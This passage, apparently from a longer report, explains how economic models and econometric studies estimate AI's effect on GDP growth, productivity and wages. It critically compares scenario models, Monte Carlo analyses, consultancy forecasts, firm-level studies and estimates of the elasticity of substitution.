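In the model, extra output pays for more chips, which automate more tasks and run more digital workers, and these produce more output. With the default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Its researchers therefore added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors give even odds that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three in place, growth still reaches 12% a year when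 AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

Actual investment in AI has already fallen far short of what GATE's planner would choose. The planner's best investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion. Epoch AI takes the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepts that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Either way, the 23% growth depends on investment that nobody made, so it is not a usable forecast for 2027.

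### Varying the assumptions

A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time and records how much the result changes. Korinek and colleagues did this for the supply of capital, which they had not measured and had kept the same in every scenario. In their extreme scenario, whether AI raises or lowers the average wage depends on how readily people invest. They had assumed that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price, which gave a GDP gain of 32%. If the stock grew by only 1%, the GDP gain would be 21% and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP would be 43% higher than without AI and the average wage 30% higher.

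Changing inputs one at a time doesn't show the effect of changing several together. In the TFP product for the substantial scenario, replacing only m with its extreme value raises the result from 3.2% to 5.4%. Replacing only d gives 4.9%, and replacing only a gives 5.8%. The three separate increases add up to 6.3 percentage points, but making all three changes at once adds 11.2.

In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer draws every uncertain input at random, runs the model and repeats this many times. A small version can be worked out by hand. If m, d and a each take their modest, substantial or extreme value with equal probability, there are 27 equally likely combinations. The median TFP gain is 3.2%, the mean is 4.1%, and only one combination reaches 14.4%. This assumes the inputs are independent, but better AI would probably spread faster and also save more on each task. If the three inputs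 always moved together, the chance of a 14.4% gain would be one in three instead of one in 27.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, used 1,000 random draws to compare two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can also replace workers and researchers:

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

H is the number of human workers, N the number of agents, and ω the number of people whose work one agent can do. N depends on the stock of computing hardware. In Tool World, N is zero, but AI makes each researcher 10% to 90% more productive. The results for the RAND study were:

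| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs pull this average up. At the median growth rates, 4.6% a year for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, it would be 1.65 times as large.

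The extremes come from very wide input ranges. An agent does the work of one to ten people, a unit of computing runs between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents, and society invests between 0.3% and 10% of output in computing. Together, these ranges allow the amount of machine labour to vary more than 300,000-fold before any feedback. Sytsma found that the number of agents per unit of computing and the investment share explained more of the difference between the two worlds than any other inputs. He graded the evidence for the investment range as weak and found no direct evidence for the number of agents. The spread of results therefore reflects uncertainty about the inputs, and the share of runs that end in explosive growth is not the probability of explosive growth.

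Random draws can be more useful for choosing policies than for forecasting. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* compares policies by how often they achieve their aims across many simulated futures. A policy that does well in nearly all of them is attractive even if nobody knows which future is most likely.

The three designs differ mainly in where the assumptions stop and the calculation begins:

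| Model | Taken as given | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | AI's abilities, adoption and gain per task | GDP, capital, wages, labour share, unemployment |
| GATE | Computing needed for full automation, returns to AI research, TFP outside AI | Investment, computing, automation, GDP |
| Sytsma | Investment shares, computing prices, agents per unit of computing | Number of agents, technology, GDP |

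Calculating more inside the model does not make a forecast more reliable. GATE, for example, calculates the path of automation instead of assuming it, but it has to assume how much computation full automation requires, which is no easier to measure.

### The consultancies' headline figures

Before these models, many of the best-known estimates of AI's effect on growth came from consultancies. In 2016, Accenture treated AI as a third factor of production, a hybrid of labour and capital. It compared baseline growth in 2035 for 12 developed economies with growth once they had fully absorbed AI. For the US, annual growth was 2.6% in the baseline and 4.6% with AI. The calculation assumed full absorption, so it does not estimate how quickly firms would adopt AI.

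PwC combined econometrics with simulation in work it published in 2017 and 2018. It first estimated from past data how technology affects productivity, and assessed how much AI could improve products. It then fed the results into a general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. In the simulation, AI raised world GDP in 2030 by $15.7 trillion, or 14%. More than half of the gain came from consumers' demand for better and more personalised products. PwC described the figure as the size of a potential prize, not a forecast of growth. A margin of error on the econometric estimates would not cover the larger uncertainty about whether AI will affect the economy as the technologies in the data did.

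In 2018, McKinsey simulated the adoption of AI. In its model, about 70% of companies use at least one of five types of AI by 2030, and AI adds $13 trillion to world output, or about 1.2 percentage points of growth a year. The $13 trillion is net of the costs of the transition and of harms such as the spending lost when people lose their jobs.

McKinsey's total is smaller than PwC's in dollars but larger as a percentage of world GDP (16% versus 14%), because McKinsey compared its $13 trillion with GDP at the time of the study, while PwC used projected GDP in 2030. McKinsey's gain would be about 12% of PwC's baseline of roughly $112 trillion.

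### Mistakes in reading the results

A reader can make the same mistake with a single model. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 49% higher than in 2024, 40% higher than in mid-2026 and 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but only the last figure measures AI's effect. With GATE, a reader can make the opposite mistake by subtracting the world's usual growth of about 3% a year. The model has no technical progress outside AI, so its results never included most of that growth.

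Even a gain measured against the right baseline may be gross rather than net, because GDP includes machines that only replace worn-out ones. In the extreme scenario, the extra capital is worth almost twice what annual GDP would have been without AI. At the model's depreciation rate of 5% a year, replacing what wears out takes nearly 10 of the 32 percentage points of extra GDP. GDP minus depreciation, which has a smaller baseline, therefore rises 27%. The deduction would probably be larger if the model treated chips separately, because they lose value faster than buildings do. Sytsma's figures for Agent World are also gross in that they leave out losses from social disruption and serious harm caused by AI, which he assumed would not occur.

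Readers also mistake scenarios for predictions, and default settings encourage this. The podcast notes *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* call GATE's 23% growth in 2027 a "headline grabber". The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), had advised against treating the outputs as precise predictions, and Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as future work. Anthropic's three scenarios carry no probabilities, and co-author Peter McCrory told Axios that they were "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). But economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave its rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance.

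The middle of three scenarios is not necessarily the most likely, though readers can easily assume it is. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median GDP gain was 8.6%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. That scenario is therefore close to public expectations, but those expectations may be wrong. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

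The hardest fault to notice is a range that covers uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about its form. Korinek and colleagues keep the elasticity at 0.5 in every scenario, and none of their scenarios includes rapid progress in robots or lets research speed up automation. GATE's users can change how easily tasks substitute for one another, but the value then stays fixed for the whole simulation. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, warned that many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile if substitutability changed as AI improved. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On not feeling the AGI* pointed out that GATE effectively has only one consumer good. People in the model therefore cannot get enough of what AI provides and switch to goods that it does not make cheaper.

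In all 1,000 of Sytsma's Agent World runs, agents are perfect substitutes for people. If an economy went from one agent per worker to ten, each as productive as a person, with no change in other capital or technology, output would triple under his formula. It would rise by less than 50% if people and agents did different, equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if people and AI were complements, but the runs don't test this because every random draw uses the same formula.

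## Estimating AI's effect from economic data

The scenario models take their most important numbers as given, including how much AI raises a worker's output and how easily machines replace people. Econometricians try to estimate such numbers from data, as PwC did for older technologies in the first stage of its forecast.

Researchers begin with an equation that links output to its inputs, then choose something measurable to represent AI. The hardest step is identification, because growing or well-managed firms are more likely to use AI, so researchers need differences in AI use that growth did not cause. A computer then finds the parameter values that best fit the data, each with a standard error. If the equation is right, an interval of about two standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true value 95% of the time. Finally, researchers change the equation, the measure of AI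 or the sample to see whether the estimate changes.

### A production function for 67 countries

Katz and Jung (2026), in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI*, followed these steps for whole countries. Their production function has two levels. The inner one combines two groups of workers, for example those with only primary education and everyone else, into a single quantity of effective labour, E:

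E = [β × (e^(δ₁ × AI) × L₁)^θ + (1−β) × (e^(δ₂ × AI) × L₂)^θ]^(1/θ)

The outer level combines effective labour with capital:

Y = A × [α × E^ρ + (1−α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on labour; in earlier formulas it was the weight on capital. Both levels are CES functions. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−θ) between the two groups of workers and 1/(1−ρ) between workers and capital. A value of 1 for θ or ρ means perfect substitutes, 0 means Cobb-Douglas, and a negative value means an elasticity below one.

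AI enters the equation as a multiplier on workers' productivity. If δ × AI is 0.1, each worker does as much as 1.105 workers did before. Each group of workers has its own δ, so AI can raise one group's productivity more than the other's. The equation has no term like U in Hanson's model, which represents work that machines do by themselves.

Katz and Jung measured AI use by estimated visits to the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity. These figures exist for every country, but they include visits by students and people using AI for fun, and they leave out AI that firms build into their own software. In the OECD countries that also report the share of firms using AI, the correlation between the two measures is 0.7.

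Katz and Jung used data for 34 quarters, from the first quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2025. They estimated the AI coefficients from only the last 11, beginning with the quarter in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and used the first 23 to estimate the same production function without AI. The paper's abstract gives the period as 2022–2025, while its introduction gives 2017–2025.

Ordinary regression cannot estimate the parameters because they are inside exponents. Katz and Jung instead used nonlinear least squares, which starts from guessed values and adjusts them until the squared errors stop shrinking. They also gave each country, year and quarter its own constant, called a fixed effect, to absorb lasting differences between countries and shocks that hit every country at once, such as the pandemic. The table shows the results for workers grouped by education, with standard errors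 in brackets.

| | Starting guess | 2017–2022, no AI | 2022–2025, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (workers and capital) | −0.8 | −0.577 (0.253) | −0.712 (0.060) |
| θ (between worker groups) | 0.8 | 1 (imposed) | 0.878 (0.632) |
| β (weight on primary-educated workers) | 0.4 | 0.352 (0.117) | 0.420 (0.147) |
| δ, primary education | 0.2 | – | 0.252 (0.053) |
| δ, secondary or higher | 0.2 | – | 0.190 (0.026) |
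| Variation in log GDP explained | – | 99.7% | 94.9% |

Both δ coefficients are well above zero, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. Katz and Jung also grouped workers by hours, type of contract, vulnerability and sector, and found a significant gain for every group except agricultural workers. They calculated that AI had raised GDP in the average country by 0.008%, which is $80 million in an economy of $1 trillion, but gave no margin of error.

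Katz and Jung found no evidence that AI had made it easier to replace one group of workers with another. This null result is weak because the 95% interval for θ runs from about −0.4 to 2.1, which covers everything from an elasticity of 0.7 to perfect substitutes. A more precise estimate was hardly possible with these data, since much of the information on worker groups is annual and they had to fill in the quarterly values. They also interpreted the change in ρ as a sign that workers and capital had become stronger complements, but the change is only about half its standard error.

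The δ coefficients are also open to doubt. The paper's list of variables gives AI in millions of visits, with no adjustment for population. On that scale, a δ of 0.252 means each extra million visits a quarter makes primary-educated workers 29% more productive, whether the country is as small as Malta or as large as India. At the sample average of 19 million visits, these workers would be 127 times as productive as they would be without AI.

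The estimates of ρ, θ, β and δ are also close to the starting guesses, and the fit is worse than before AI. The worse fit is odd because the country constants alone should explain nearly all the variation in log GDP over less than three years. The search may have stopped before it reached the best fit. Katz and Jung say they relaxed the stopping rule where the routine had trouble. They also restarted the search from their own estimates and got almost the same results, but a search that had stalled would probably stall there again. Starting from very different values, such as a δ of zero, would be a better test. The true effect on GDP may well have been tiny, but these coefficients are poor evidence that it was.

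Running the method on simulated data with known parameters can catch such problems. Agyekum (2026) did this in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* before applying for access to confidential Canadian records. In a simulated panel of 20,000 firms, the method estimated exponents of 0.58 on labour and 0.34 on capital, compared with true values of 0.60 and 0.30. The simulation also showed that a common test of whether two groups were already following different trends falsely detected a difference far too often when there were only about 40 industries.

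### A second method and a much larger answer

Katz and Jung checked their result with difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. If productivity rises 6% in countries that adopt AI and 2% in countries that do not, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The method assumes that without AI, productivity would have grown equally in both groups.

Almost every country gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no comparison group without it. Katz and Jung therefore counted a country as treated once its visits to AI websites passed a threshold, and compared it with countries still below the threshold. They tried four thresholds.

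| Visits per 100 inhabitants | Effect on output per worker | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0% | −4.7% to 22.7% |
| 75 | 5.7% | 1.2% to 10.2% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.0% to 9.8% |
| 125 | 2.5% | −0.4% to 5.4% |

The researchers concluded that AI raises productivity by 2.5 to 5.7% once enough people use it, and that 50 visits per 100 inhabitants are too few. But the estimate at 50 visits is the largest of the four, just less precise.

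These effects are 300 to 700 times the 0.008% from the production function. That figure is for the average country, while these effects are only for countries above a threshold, but this difference cannot explain the gap. Even if only one of the 67 countries had gained 2.5% and the others nothing, the average gain would be 0.04%, almost five times the production function estimate.

The larger figures probably include the effects of things other than AI. Rich countries with good internet access tend to pass the thresholds first, and they differ from other countries in their industries, energy prices and recovery from the pandemic. Country fixed effects remove only the differences that stay constant over these few years. Katz and Jung tested whether the groups were already diverging just before treatment and found no significant divergence. With so few periods and such wide intervals, the test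 could easily miss a divergence of one or two per cent.

### Comparing firms

Firm data allow closer comparisons than country data, because there are thousands of firms and only 67 countries in the sample. Workplace experiments isolate AI's effect better still, because the researcher decides who uses it. But Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants do narrow tasks, and that researchers prompt them to use AI and often train them. In ordinary firms, people choose whether and how to use it.

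One solution is to compare firms by their exposure to AI instead of their use of it. Agyekum's design measures exposure as the share of a firm's payroll that went, before ChatGPT, to occupations whose tasks a language model can do. It then tests whether productivity grew faster after 2022 in the more exposed firms of the same industry. Later growth cannot have caused a firm's earlier mix of jobs. But this works only if nothing else favoured firms with many office workers after 2022, and demand for digital services was also changing then.

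Another solution is an instrument, something that affects a firm's AI use but has no other connection with its productivity. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) uses the number of policies promoting AI in a firm's province. Because a province that promotes AI may also help its firms in other ways, the researchers tested whether the policies predicted productivity in firms with no AI. They report that the results support the instrument.

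*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studied about 12,000 firms a year in the European Union from 2019 to 2024. Firms that used AI had 16% higher turnover per employee than others of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. When the comparison also accounted for assets, investment, profits and debt, the gap shrank to 2.8%. Most of the 16% gap therefore came from other differences between firms that used AI and firms that didn't.

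To deal with differences that the controls missed, they matched each European firm with five similar American firms and replaced its AI use with that of the majority of those American firms. The estimated effect was then 4.1%. They found no significant effect on employment. Productivity gains were larger in medium and large firms, and in firms that also invested in software, data or training.

Good management may still account for some of the 4.1%, despite the comparison with American firms. The researchers matched firms partly on innovation and on whether managers formally track performance, but did not then control for either. A well-managed European firm is therefore matched with well-managed American ones, which are more likely to use AI. The survey question also combined AI with "big data analytics", and four of the six years came before generative AI was widely available.

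In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used listed companies' quarterly calls with investors to identify which firms had adopted AI. They counted a firm as an adopter once its calls had described actual use of AI, or investment in it, for two quarters in a row. They then paired 1,296 adopters with similar firms that never met this standard. Adopters' revenue per employee grew more slowly than that of the matched firms before ChatGPT's release and faster afterwards. Adopters' employment growth slowed by 0.7 percentage points a year in the later period.

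Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to administrative records of their earnings and hours. Workers saved 3% of their time on average, but neither earnings nor hours changed measurably. In a later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

| Study | Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
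| Aldasoro and colleagues | Turnover per employee | +4.1% | 0.4% to 7.8% |
| Rice and Guerrini, before ChatGPT | Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 points a year | −2.7 to −0.2 |
| Rice and Guerrini, after ChatGPT | Growth in revenue per employee | +1.6 points a year | −0.1 to 3.3 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours | No measurable effect | Within 2% |

The Danish result is the most precise, but it does not measure productivity. Output per hour can rise without a change in pay if employers keep the gains or customers get lower prices. The two studies of firms measure something close to productivity, but both are compatible with effects from almost nothing to several per cent.

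Errors in measuring AI use probably pull many such estimates towards zero. If half of the variation in a measure of AI is random error, a simple regression gives an estimate only half the size of the true effect. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to classify sentences from the calls, and its labels matched those of human readers 87% of the time. When they counted only the sentences labelled with the highest confidence, the estimated slowdown in employment growth rose from 1.4 to 2.7 points, though this also halved the number of firms.

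### From firms to a whole economy

If AI makes the firms that use it 4.1% more productive, and those firms produce 40% of a country's output, multiplying the two figures gives a national gain of 1.6%. This estimate is correct only if AI doesn't affect the other firms.

Productivity gains at firms that adopt AI often do not carry over to the whole economy. Suppose two firms each have ten workers and $100 of sales, and one adopts AI and takes $4 of sales from the other. The adopter now looks 8% more productive than its rival, with sales of $104 against $96, but their combined sales are still $200. Economists call this business stealing. Turnover per employee, the main measure in the European study, is especially prone to this distortion.

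Firms can also learn from one another, which biases the comparison the other way. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) examines one channel, in which firms hire AI specialists from other firms. If a rival copies an adopter's methods and both become 3% more productive, their combined output rises by 3% but the gap between them is zero. For the same reason, no comparison between firms can detect a benefit that reaches all of them equally, such as cheaper software.

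Later adopters may also gain less than early ones. Firms that expect the largest gains have the most reason to adopt first, and AI may help less as it moves into tasks that suit it less. Agyekum designed his method to measure this decline, but has so far applied it only to invented data. Finally, if higher output per worker comes from extra equipment, firms have to pay for that equipment. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute their 4% gain to more capital per worker, so forecasters should not count it as a gain in TFP.

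Comparing whole industries removes some of these problems, because sales that one firm takes from another in the same industry cancel out. The best-known example is a study of industrial robots by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. As an instrument, they used the share of an industry's work that was in occupations robots could later take over. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, without significantly reducing total employment. Unlike anyone studying AI today, Graetz and Michaels could count the machines they were studying and had 14 years of data.

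The American national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effect on industries indirectly. In its baseline model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the rise in national productivity since late 2022.

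An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described in Quality Digest, shows why such correlations are hard to interpret. Industries whose workers reported saving 1% more time with AI had 2.7% faster productivity growth relative to their earlier trend. Saving 1% of working time should raise output per hour by only about 1%, so most of the 2.7% must come from something else unless workers greatly underestimate the time they save. The correlation was 0.32, so differences in time saved account for only about a tenth of the variation in this growth between industries.

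Extra equipment is one possible cause of faster productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that industries more exposed to AI became more capital-intensive between 2021 and 2024. Economists at the Dallas Fed also found faster productivity growth in exposed industries, and used data from other countries to check whether AI was responsible.

### How readily capital replaces labour

Econometricians have estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour thousands of times, and forecasts depend heavily on its value. Most estimates measure how much more capital per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the cost of renting capital. If relative wages rise 10% and capital per worker rises 5%, the elasticity is about 0.5.

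Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, describe three ways to do this. A researcher can fit the whole CES formula, as Katz and Jung did, replace it with a simpler approximation, or use the conditions under which firms maximise profit. The last approach leads to

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r) + (σ−1) × log(A_K/A_L)

where w is the wage, r is the rental price of capital, and A_K and A_L are the efficiency of capital and labour. Nobody observes A_K and A_L directly. If the true elasticity is 0.5, relative wages rise 10% and workers also become 4% more efficient, capital per worker rises by 7%. A researcher who ignored the change in efficiency would estimate an elasticity of 0.7.

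Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke's (2020) meta-analysis, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert and colleagues combined 3,186 estimates from 121 studies of many countries. The average was 0.9, close to the value of one that the Cobb-Douglas form assumes, but correcting for publication bias lowered it to 0.5.

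Publication bias arises when researchers or journals prefer statistically significant results. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5. A precise study with a standard error of 0.1 will nearly always get a significant result, but a noisy one with a standard error of 0.4 will get one only if its estimate is above about 0.8. If only significant results are published, the published noisy studies will all report elasticities that are too high. Gechert and colleagues detected the bias by finding that estimates with larger standard errors tended to be larger.

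Elasticity estimates are higher in studies that compare countries rather than industries, and in studies that leave out firms' decisions about capital. Gechert and colleagues' preferred methods give an average of 0.3 and an upper limit of 0.6. The next table applies these values to the earlier example, in which machine and human work have equal weights, machine work grows 100-fold and human work does not change.

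| Basis | Elasticity | Output, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| Average of published estimates | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, high end | 0.87 | 6.8 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, low end | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Corrected, with preferred methods | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Both meta-analyses reject Cobb-Douglas, but their explanations for the variation in estimates differ. Knoblach and colleagues attribute it mainly to how researchers model technical progress, while Gechert and colleagues found that this made little systematic difference. The estimate of 0.3 also depends partly on a judgement about which methods are best. The evidence that the elasticity is below one is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value.

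Estimates of θ, which measures how readily one kind of worker replaces another, have similar problems. Havranek and Irsova found that researchers under-report insignificant results when estimating the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers. Researchers also usually estimate the inverse of the elasticity, so measurement error that shrinks the inverse raises the estimated elasticity. If the true elasticity is 2, for example, an error that shrinks its inverse from 0.5 to 0.35 raises the estimate to about 2.9.

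None of these figures is an elasticity between labour and AI. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, total capital combines so many kinds of equipment that its elasticity is a poor guide to AI's, and the figure for a whole economy can differ from the one for a firm. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes the same limitation in estimates from American factories, because they cover traditional capital. In Yango's model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages unless the elasticity between labour and AI is well above standard estimates. This result is reassuring only if AI resembles the machinery economists have studied so far.

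### Gains that arrive late

A small or negative estimate may also mean that it was made too early. Firms that adopt a major new technology often have to reorganise work, retrain staff and prepare data before they benefit from it. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises.

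Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and produce 100 units of output. They then spend four of those hours reorganising the firm around AI. Output falls to 96, and measured productivity falls 4%, although the four hours were an investment. Later the staff return to full production and make 106 units. Measured productivity has risen 10% from its low point, but the real improvement over the starting level is 6%. Measuring only the first period would make AI look harmful, and measuring from the low point would overstate its benefit.

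Two surveys of executives are consistent with AI's benefits being delayed, but also with executives being too optimistic. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues) found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, all respondents expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, found that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

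Researchers can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing result unless they test it separately. The J-curve predicts that the same firm will first do worse and then better. Rice and Guerrini interpret their results as a J-curve, with a dip before ChatGPT and the start of a rise afterwards. But they divided the data by calendar date, not by how long each firm had used AI. Firms that adopted AI after ChatGPT count only towards the later estimate, when according to the J-curve they should have been in their dip. The improvement could equally be due to better AI.

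To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow the same firms for longer and count the hours spent on reorganisation as investment. By the end of 2025, a firm that adopted AI at the end of 2023 had only eight quarters of accounts after adoption, too few if reorganising takes several years.

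## When past data can and cannot predict a changed production function

A few more years of accounts would show whether the gains at firms using AI were just delayed. But an econometric estimate describes the economy that produced the data, so the extra years would not show whether AI is about to change the production function.

### The Lucas critique and structural breaks

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data can disappear when circumstances change, because it partly reflects decisions people made under the old circumstances. For example, unemployment in the 1960s tended to be low when inflation was high, but this relationship depended on people not expecting the inflation. If a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs would vanish.

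Economists call a parameter structural if it stays the same when circumstances change. Labour's product share of 0.25 in Hanson's example partly reflects employers' decision not to buy machine workers at current prices. Cheaper machines would change that decision, so the share is not structural.

A structural break is a date at which a model's parameters change. Statistical tests need data from before and after a break to find it. If growth normally varies by 2 percentage points from year to year and its average jumps from 2% to 4%, it takes about four years for the new average to be two standard errors above the old one.

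### An econometrician in Hanson's economy

Suppose an econometrician in Hanson's economy has excellent data on output, labour, computers and other capital from before machine workers are cheap enough to hire. The econometrician estimates every product share correctly, including 0.02 for computers, and forecasts growth of 4.3% a year. If the margin of error on the computer share is plus or minus 0.005, the forecast ranges from 3.9% to 4.7%.

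Then the wage reaches the amount a computer has to earn, investors start building machine workers, and growth rises to 45%. After ten years at that rate, output is 90 times as large, while the econometrician expected it to be 1.5 times as large.

The estimates contained no error. Before the switch, machine labour U is zero, so the labour term H + U equals H in every observation. An economy in which machines could never replace workers would have produced the same data, so neither another century of observations from before the switch nor a better statistical method could have distinguished the two economies.

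The estimates are still useful, because Hanson's equation gives 45% growth with the same product shares that gave 4.3%. The econometrician was missing only the fact that machines could do human work.

A forecaster who assumes that the production function will change has no output data to support that assumption. One forecaster might expect the change in five years, another in fifty, and a third might rule it out, and their models would all fit the past data equally well.

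The best argument for extrapolating anyway is that growth has been steady. US income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Taylor 2026), which summarizes work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Electrification, antibiotics, the internet and computers did not change the long-run rate, even though a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) suggests that ideas get harder to find, so each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing, and AI may do the same. But he calls this the worst case and expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years. All those inventions left people with essential work to do, and Hanson's econometrician would also have seen steady growth until the switch.

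### Data on costs and abilities

The switch in Hanson's model depends only on the cost of machine labour and the wage, so an observer could forecast it from prices alone. In the earlier example of a $1 million machine, the switch comes after about five years. If the machine needed ten times as much computing, it would come about six years later. Even a large error in estimating the computing needed changes the date only moderately, provided the price trend continues.

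Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, that one such price, the price of "intelligence", has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to their abstract in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. A decline that large would take 20 years at Hanson's rate. Yet employers have not replaced most workers, so the price of running a model is probably not the main obstacle to replacing them.

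The AI cost to compare with a worker's wage is the full cost of a finished job, including checks and failed attempts. In a hypothetical case, a person does a task for $50, while an AI attempt costs $2, takes $15 worth of someone's time to check, and succeeds 60% of the time. Repeating this until an attempt succeeds costs about $28 on average. Making the AI free would only lower that to $25, while raising its success rate to 90% at the original price would lower it to about $19.

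The other thing to track is AI's ability. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR's record of how long a task AI can complete. Increases in that length show that AI is getting closer to doing whole jobs, possibly years before output responds. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and extending the trend to physical work, as the post does, requires a further assumption.

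Researchers can also check which jobs machines have already taken over. In Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson describes a study he co-wrote on 832 US jobs before ChatGPT. Pay and employment helped predict automation. The main change over two decades may have been that tasks gradually became easier to automate as machines took over neighbouring ones.

Costs and abilities can help us estimate when a switch happens, but how much growth follows depends on the production function, especially the elasticity of substitution.

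### An elasticity that could be above or below one

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below one, but the margin of error can include one. For example, an estimate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.1 has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.1. In the table, output starts at 1, machine and human work start with equal weights, machine work grows 30% a year and human work does not change.

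| Elasticity | Output after 10 years | Output after 50 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 78 | 512 |
| 1.1 | 4.0 | 4,500 | None |

Output at the top of the interval is about one and a half times output at the bottom after ten years, and 900 times after 50 years. The study cannot establish whether there is a ceiling. If machine work grew only 10% a year, the ten-year results would lie between 1.53 and 1.63, so the elasticity would hardly matter.

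Ten years is long enough for the elasticity to matter if machines improve in a sudden jump. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, worked out the extreme case, in which tasks that make up a share s of GDP become free and unlimited while the output of all other tasks stays the same. GDP is then multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive labour is perhaps a third of GDP. Making it unlimited would raise GDP by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3 (the paper rounds this to 18%), 50% with 0.5 and 238% with 0.75. With an elasticity of one, the gain would be infinite.

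Taylor also reports a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, citing a later article by Jones in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. For that larger share, the formula gives 19% if the elasticity is 0.2 but 35% if it is 0.3, so the two figures agree by coincidence.

The formula also leaves out anything displaced workers might produce elsewhere. With a share of one third and an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19% if these workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them.

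The history of computers suggests an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income earned by information technology rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing became much cheaper and more widespread. In Hanson's gradual model, where the elasticity is exactly one, a falling share would mean that people were taking jobs back from computers. However, an AI system that can take over new tasks by itself may behave differently from past computers.

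### Recovering past automation from industry accounts

Jones and Tonetti have gone furthest in joining the two methods. They measured how much automation contributed to past growth, then used the results to simulate the future. In their model, either a worker or a machine does each task, whichever is cheaper, and tasks combine with an elasticity of 0.3. Adding up the tasks gives

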